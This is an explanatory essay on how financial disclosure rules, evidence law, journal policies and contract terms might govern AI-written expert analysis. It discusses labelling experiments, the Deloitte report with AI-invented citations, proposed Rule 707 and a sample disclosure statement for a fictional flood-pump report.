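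A third group of customers received the joint advice with the label "human advice", which hid the model's role. They followed it no more than customers who knew about both the banker and the model. Disclosing the AI therefore did not measurably reduce trust when a person was also involved. A follow-up experiment suggested that the banker made people more comfortable with the advice but did not make them think it was better. The extra trust helped customers here because the advice was good, but a banker who merely clicked "approve" might reassure them just as much.

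*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tested the effect of the label separately from that of the writing style. The study used financial advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a professional planner and an online forum, with the same facts and recommendation in each version. The 285 participants saw the correct label, no label or a wrong one.

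Participants preferred the professional style to the AI style on eight of ten measures even without labels, and correct labels changed little. Wrong labels had a larger effect. Participants scored text in the AI style higher for overall quality and for fitting the person's situation when it carried a human label, with a small to medium effect size. The advice was the same, so the higher scores came from the false label.

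The AI label may also have made people read more critically, because differences between the writing styles were clearest when the text carried that label. Kapadia and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory. They also held the quality of the advice constant, so the experiment cannot show whether a label helps people reject bad advice. It does suggest that regulators should worry more about AI text presented as an expert's work than about AI text with no label.

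### Do automated analysts do worse than human ones?

An AI label would be a useful warning if AI reports were reliably worse, but Haque and colleagues' comparison gave mixed results. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study from before the current language models in which an "AI analyst", trained on company disclosures and industry and economic data, outperformed most human analysts.

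On personal advice, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared portfolios recommended by professional advisers with those recommended by language models. According to Greubel and colleagues, the models' recommendations varied with the model and the prompt, and differed systematically from the professionals'.

Analysts who work with AI can also produce broader reports with less accurate forecasts. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024. After the data supplier FactSet added a generative AI tool to its platform in December 2023, reports that cited FactSet used 26% more information sources and 21% more methods of analysis than before, relative to other reports, and came out faster. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate on average.

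Accuracy fell mainly among overloaded analysts, such as those who covered complex portfolios or revised several companies' forecasts on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no decline. A simpler machine-learning program that used the same information was slightly more accurate than the analysts and did not get worse. Xue and colleagues conclude that the tool gave busy analysts more information than they could check. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers could see only whether a report cited FactSet, not whether the analyst had used the AI tool.

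If it is right, "AI was used" would be a poor guide to which of these reports to distrust, and the number of companies the analyst was covering might be a better one. The reports also prompted less unusual trading than others, which suggests that investors, too, found the extra material hard to use. This is a reason to be cautious about adding long AI disclosures to research notes.

### Protections that do not depend on the reader

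A ban removes a conflict of interest, so the reader doesn't have to allow for it. EU law already prohibits incentives for staff to recommend one investment when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a similar limit applies to programming an AI system to favour a product. Such a limit would be easier to enforce than the SEC's abandoned 2023 proposal, because an instruction to promote a fund is usually written down. But it would not remove a bias that a model learned in training, and none of these experiments tested how well a ban works.

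A duty of care makes the firm responsible for the quality of its recommendation, whatever it has disclosed. The SEC has said, for example, that recommending a more expensive product is not in a retail customer's best interest, all else being equal. Greubel and colleagues propose turning this into an automatic check. If two products offer the same benefits but one always leaves the client with less money, the firm should recommend that one only if it records a reason specific to that client. The check would work for funds that track the same index, but not for the Northmere note, because no other share is an exact substitute.

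Testing can reveal steering that a customer would miss. When Greubel and colleagues asked their model neutrally which fund was better in 1,000 random cases, it was right 99% of the time. If a regulator ran the same test on a bank's app and the app chose the better fund only half the time, the regulator would have good reason to suspect the app's instructions. It would not have to wait for complaints, which might never come, given how satisfied people were with bad advice. Testing is harder where there is no agreed right answer, as with most share ratings.

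A published track record would give readers the feedback that made disclosure work in Koch and Schmidt's experiment, but luck makes a short record hard to interpret. Suppose "buy" and "sell" ratings made by coin flip are right half the time. Over 100 independent ratings, chance alone would produce a success rate between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. Narrowing that range to 45–55% would take about 400 ratings, and an analyst who issues 15 a year would need more than 26 years to collect them.

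An AI pipeline could issue 400 ratings in a week, but because shares often rise and fall together, those ratings would be much weaker evidence of its accuracy than 400 independent ones. The supplier may also replace the model before anyone knows whether the ratings were right. A useful record would therefore have to cover several periods, include every rating, and show which version of the model produced each one. Without the complete list, a firm could publish only its successes, much as Hedgeable counted only selected accounts.

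Firms still need to disclose information for testing and track records, but to people with the time and skill to use it. Chincholikar and Chawla could compare 388 advisers because the brochures are public. A journalist or a rival firm could make similar comparisons with a complete list of ratings, and the retired teacher could benefit from their work without reading the list herself.

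## Which of these rules would suit AI-written expert analysis in other fields?

Governments, courts, journals and shareholders also rely on expert analysis that they can't easily check, and AI now writes some of it. The financial rules on method and conflicts of interest would suit most of these fields, as would the principle that a firm must describe its work truthfully. A general AI label would help no more than it does in finance. Enforcement would differ most, because most of these fields have no equivalent of an SEC examiner.

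Suppose the Calder Institute, a fictional think tank, publishes an AI-generated policy report urging a state to spend $400 million on flood pumps that would last 30 years. The report assumes that a major flood would cause $200 million of damage every 10 years, so the pumps would prevent $600 million of damage. If major floods come only every 20 years, the expected saving falls to $300 million, less than the pumps cost. Northmere Pumps, which hopes to supply them, gave the institute $150,000 last year.

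### A person who answers for the report

In finance, naming an analyst gives regulators someone to question and discourages firms from publishing opinions that nobody holds. Scholarly journals had a similar problem when researchers began listing ChatGPT as a co-author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, responded that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. It added that they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements, and that the human authors are responsible for everything in the manuscript (COPE, 2023).

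The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) takes the same position in *Use of AI by Authors*, and it expanded its guidance on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) applies the argument to systems that can do research independently. He argues that scientists who use such systems must oversee them, disclose the systems' contribution and answer questions about the results.

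The journals' rule suits AI-generated reports better than the American analyst certification does, because it makes authors responsible for a paper's accuracy, while an analyst certifies only that a report reflects what they believe. The Calder Institute should therefore name someone who accepts responsibility for the evidence as well as the recommendation.

Technical assessments are often already subject to a stronger version of this rule. American engineers need a state licence to seal a design, and they may generally seal only work that they did or directly supervised. Unlike the think tank's research director, who has no licence, an engineer who skimmed a model's calculations for the flood pumps and then sealed them would risk losing theirs.

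### Method, and the proposed Rule 707

Financial rules on disclosing methods help readers who can't see how an analyst reached a price target. Jurors likewise can't see how an AI tool reached its output. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, expert witnesses must show that their methods are reliable, including any AI tools they use. But the rule does not clearly apply when a witness without expertise presents the output. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button".

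The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the May 2026 draft, a party offering AI output without an expert would have to show that the output would help the judge or jury, was based on enough data, and came from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence reliably, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

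A homeowner suing the state over a flood might offer a chatbot's estimate that major floods come every 10 years. Disclosing that a model produced the estimate would satisfy the notice requirement but would not make the estimate admissible. The draft is therefore stricter than the financial rules, which let a firm publish its analysis without first proving that the method works.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May 2026 that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted eight to one in 2025 to seek comments on an earlier version, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. It then heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). In May 2026 it revised the draft but chose to study it further.

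The committee also planned an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the rulemaking as now stalled, with attorneys and judges protesting.

Commenters disagreed about whether AI evidence offered without an expert is a problem yet. In testimony that U.S. Courts (2026) published, one witness reported finding no case in which anyone had tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence without expert testimony is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. They could both be right, because the witness's finding covers only generative AI, and AI evidence also includes facial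 recognition, which does not generate text.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, and Bellin would extend this rule to AI output, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Courts could still admit some AI output, as they do some hearsay. Furman's committee thought hearsay law was a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts often exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker.

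Ontario may act sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported on 3 November that draft civil rules would cover AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due that month.

No judge keeps weak evidence out of a policy report, so readers need to see the method even more. The Calder Institute should state how often it assumes floods will occur and show how its result changes if they occur every 20 years. Anyone could then compare the assumption with past floods. EU and British rules already require this kind of disclosure for investment recommendations.

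### Conflicts of interest and proxy voting

The rules on disclosing conflicts of interest need little adaptation, because other fields have similar conflicts. Northmere may profit if the state follows the think tank's advice, just as a brokerage may profit if readers buy Northmere shares. Consultants may hope for another contract from the department they are reviewing, and expert witnesses usually earn fees from one side. US federal courts already require most paid experts in civil cases to disclose their compensation.

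The wording of the task also matters with AI. If the institute asked the model for "the case for flood pumps", it largely settled the conclusion before the model read any data. Publishing the prompt would take almost no effort and would let readers spot this.

Proxy voting falls between investment research and these other fields. Large investors vote at thousands of company meetings a year on matters such as directors and executive pay, and many pay two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, for voting recommendations. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business replaced outside proxy advisers with its own AI platform, Proxy IQ, for votes at American companies. It planned to use the platform to analyse data from more than 3,000 company meetings and make recommendations to its portfolio managers.

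The change removes one conflict of interest and makes another harder to manage. ISS sells services to companies as well as voting advice to their shareholders, so an investor may have good reason to stop relying on it. But a bank's asset manager may vote on the pay of a chief executive whose company the bank wants as a client. In 2003 the SEC suggested that an adviser could manage such a conflict by following an independent third party's recommendation under a policy set in advance, but the bank's own model is not an independent third party.

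An investment adviser must vote in its clients' best interest, whichever tool it uses. In 2020 guidance, the SEC suggested that advisers consider disclosing how much they automate their votes and in what circumstances. The guidance covered systems that automatically fill in a proxy adviser's recommendations, but the same disclosure would suit an in-house model.

American mutual funds must publish their votes every year, which gives outsiders a further check. A researcher could test whether an asset manager supports executives more often at companies that are clients of its parent bank. No share price shows whether a vote on a director was right, so researchers may learn more from this comparison than from the outcome of any single vote.

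### What journals ask authors to say about AI

Investors can use an AI-use disclosure to decide which parts of a report to check, and readers of scholarly papers have the same need. COPE expects authors to state which tool they used and how, but few seem to do so. According to *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), two research letters found that only 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI to prepare manuscripts submitted to journals, probably well below the share who used it.

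Confusion may explain some of this silence. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use. Oxford University Press updated its guidelines in response. Journals are still revising their policies, as Routledge explains in a 2 December editorial, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

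Springer Nature, a large academic publisher, now grades AI use by risk. Improving a paper's language is low-risk, while suggesting methods or interpreting results calls for more oversight and transparency. Authors may not use AI to generate conclusions, according to *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*.

Financial regulators could borrow the grading, but the ban on AI-generated conclusions would transfer less well. Authors get credit for the reasoning in a journal article, so it matters whose reasoning it is. A state deciding whether to buy flood pumps mainly needs to know whether the reasoning is sound, and a ban would rule out a good recommendation even if people had carefully checked it.

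William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures of AI use. His essay *On AI Disclosures* (2026) includes its own disclosure, which lists the tasks given to GPT-5.6 Sol, including searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that a human did all the writing. Readers who suspect an AI error therefore know to check the facts and references first.

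### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their job-seeking obligations. The report, dated 4 July 2025, contained references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025).

In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) said the client department had approved a tool based on ChatGPT to help analyse the system's computer code. Before issuing the report, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte called these "publishing related tasks" and did not mention any approval for them. It confirmed that AI had caused the citation errors.

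An AI-use disclosure limited to the approved work would therefore have drawn readers' attention to the computer code rather than the false references. A model can invent a book when completing a citation, even though formatting citations sounds as harmless as correcting grammar. Experts should disclose any task in which a model could add or change evidence in their reports, however clerical the task seems.

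In the letter of 2 September, Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology to the employment department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The SEC has penalised robo-advisers for similar gaps between what they said they did and what they actually did. A rule that firms' claims must match their practice would suit consultancy just as well, provided the client can see the records.

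Nobody with inspection powers found the errors in this case. A welfare academic took them to a journalist, and Tania Rishniw, a senior official at the department, demanded an answer from Deloitte the same day, about seven weeks after the date on the report. Deloitte eventually refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of a contract originally worth around A$440,000.

The people most affected had weaker protection than the client. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a companion document, states that the firm prepared the work solely for the Australian government and accepts no duty of care to anyone else. A person who lost welfare payments under the reviewed system could read the document but would struggle to hold Deloitte responsible for it.

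### Where the comparison with finance fails

Financial disclosure works as well as it does partly because regulators can take away a licence, examiners can demand records that the firm had to keep, and a share price eventually gives some evidence of a forecast's accuracy. The table shows how much of this exists in other fields.

| Type of analysis | Licence at risk? | Who can inspect the work? | What might later test the conclusion? |
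|---|---|---|---|
| Investment research | Usually | Regulators' examiners | The share price |
| Engineering assessment | Usually | The client, or a licensing board after a complaint | Whether the structure works |
| Expert evidence | Only in some professions | The judge and the opposing side | Usually nothing |
| Journal article | No | Editors and peer reviewers | Attempts to repeat the study |
| Government consultancy | Usually not | The client, if the contract allows it | Sometimes a later audit |
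| Think-tank report | No | Nobody, unless the author agrees | Events, perhaps decades later |

The share price is a noisy test of investment research, but the flood report is much harder to test. If the state builds the pumps and no major flood comes for 15 years, the estimate of one every 10 years could still be right. By the time the evidence is clearer, the institute may have closed and the supplier will have replaced the model many times.

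Without examiners, a dishonest author can copy the language of a careful disclosure at little risk. The institute could claim that it checked every reference, and most readers could not tell whether it had. The rules that carry over best are therefore those whose results an outsider can test, such as requirements to show assumptions and link to sources.

Clients, journals and courts can supply some of the missing enforcement. A government department could list the permitted uses of AI in its contract, require the consultant to keep prompts and drafts, and withhold payment until someone has checked the references. Journals can reject a paper, and courts can exclude evidence. A think tank that publishes on its own website faces none of these controls.

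### Can a government require disclosure from anyone who writes a report?

In the United States, a law requiring every author of a policy report to disclose AI use would probably face a serious First Amendment challenge. *Lowe* left open how far the government can license people who publish financial advice, and arguments about public spending receive even stronger protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not ban anonymous campaign leaflets. A law requiring a named person on every policy report would raise much the same problem.

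The Court has also limited compulsory notices from people without a licence. California required certain unlicensed pregnancy centres to tell the public they were unlicensed. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court found that this probably violated the First Amendment, because the state had not shown a real harm and the notice was too burdensome. Governments have more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising, so a rule against misdescribing a paid consultancy service would be easier to defend.

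These limits matter less when the government is the customer. A state that commissions the flood report can require disclosure in the contract, and the institute can decline the work.

European law already goes further. Article 50 of the AI Act fits the flood report much better than it fits a note on a pump maker's shares, though the institute could still avoid the label under the exception for reviewed text.

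### A disclosure statement for the flood report

The institute could put the six lines below on the report's first page. All the details are invented.

| Line in the statement | Financial rule it comes from | Could a reader verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana Reyes, research director, agrees with the recommendation and answers for the report's accuracy." | American analyst certification; EU and British duty to give names and job titles. The promise about accuracy comes from journals. | The name and job, but not the opinion |
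| "We assume a major flood every 10 years, costing $200 million. At one every 20 years, the pumps cost more than they save." | EU and British duty to give assumptions and a sensitivity analysis | Yes, using flood records and simple arithmetic |
| "Northmere Pumps, a possible supplier, gave us $150,000 last year." | American, EU and British rules on conflicts | Only if the donor or the institute publishes its donations |
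| "A language model (name and version) proposed the flood frequency, drafted the text and formatted the references. In 31 of 50 runs, it proposed a frequency at which the pumps would pay for themselves." | Indian duty to disclose the extent of AI use. No financial rule specifically requires the results of repeated runs. | No, unless the institute publishes its prompts and data and the same model is still available |
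| "Two researchers opened all 84 references and confirmed that each supports the sentence citing it." | The SEC's requirement that claims match practice | Partly; a single invented source would show that the claim is false |
| "We will keep all prompts, drafts and sources for five years and show them to the state auditor on request." | American record-keeping rules; EU and British duty to substantiate recommendations | No, but the auditor could |

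A reader can fully verify only the line about flood frequency. It is also the most useful line for the decision, because the pumps pay for themselves only if major floods come at least once every 15 years. Knowing about the donation gives the reader a reason to check the flood frequency assumption more closely.

The line about references addresses the fault in Deloitte's report. Checking 84 references at five minutes each would take seven hours. A state considering a $400 million purchase could reasonably require this check before paying for the report, and could ask its own staff to repeat it on ten references chosen at random.
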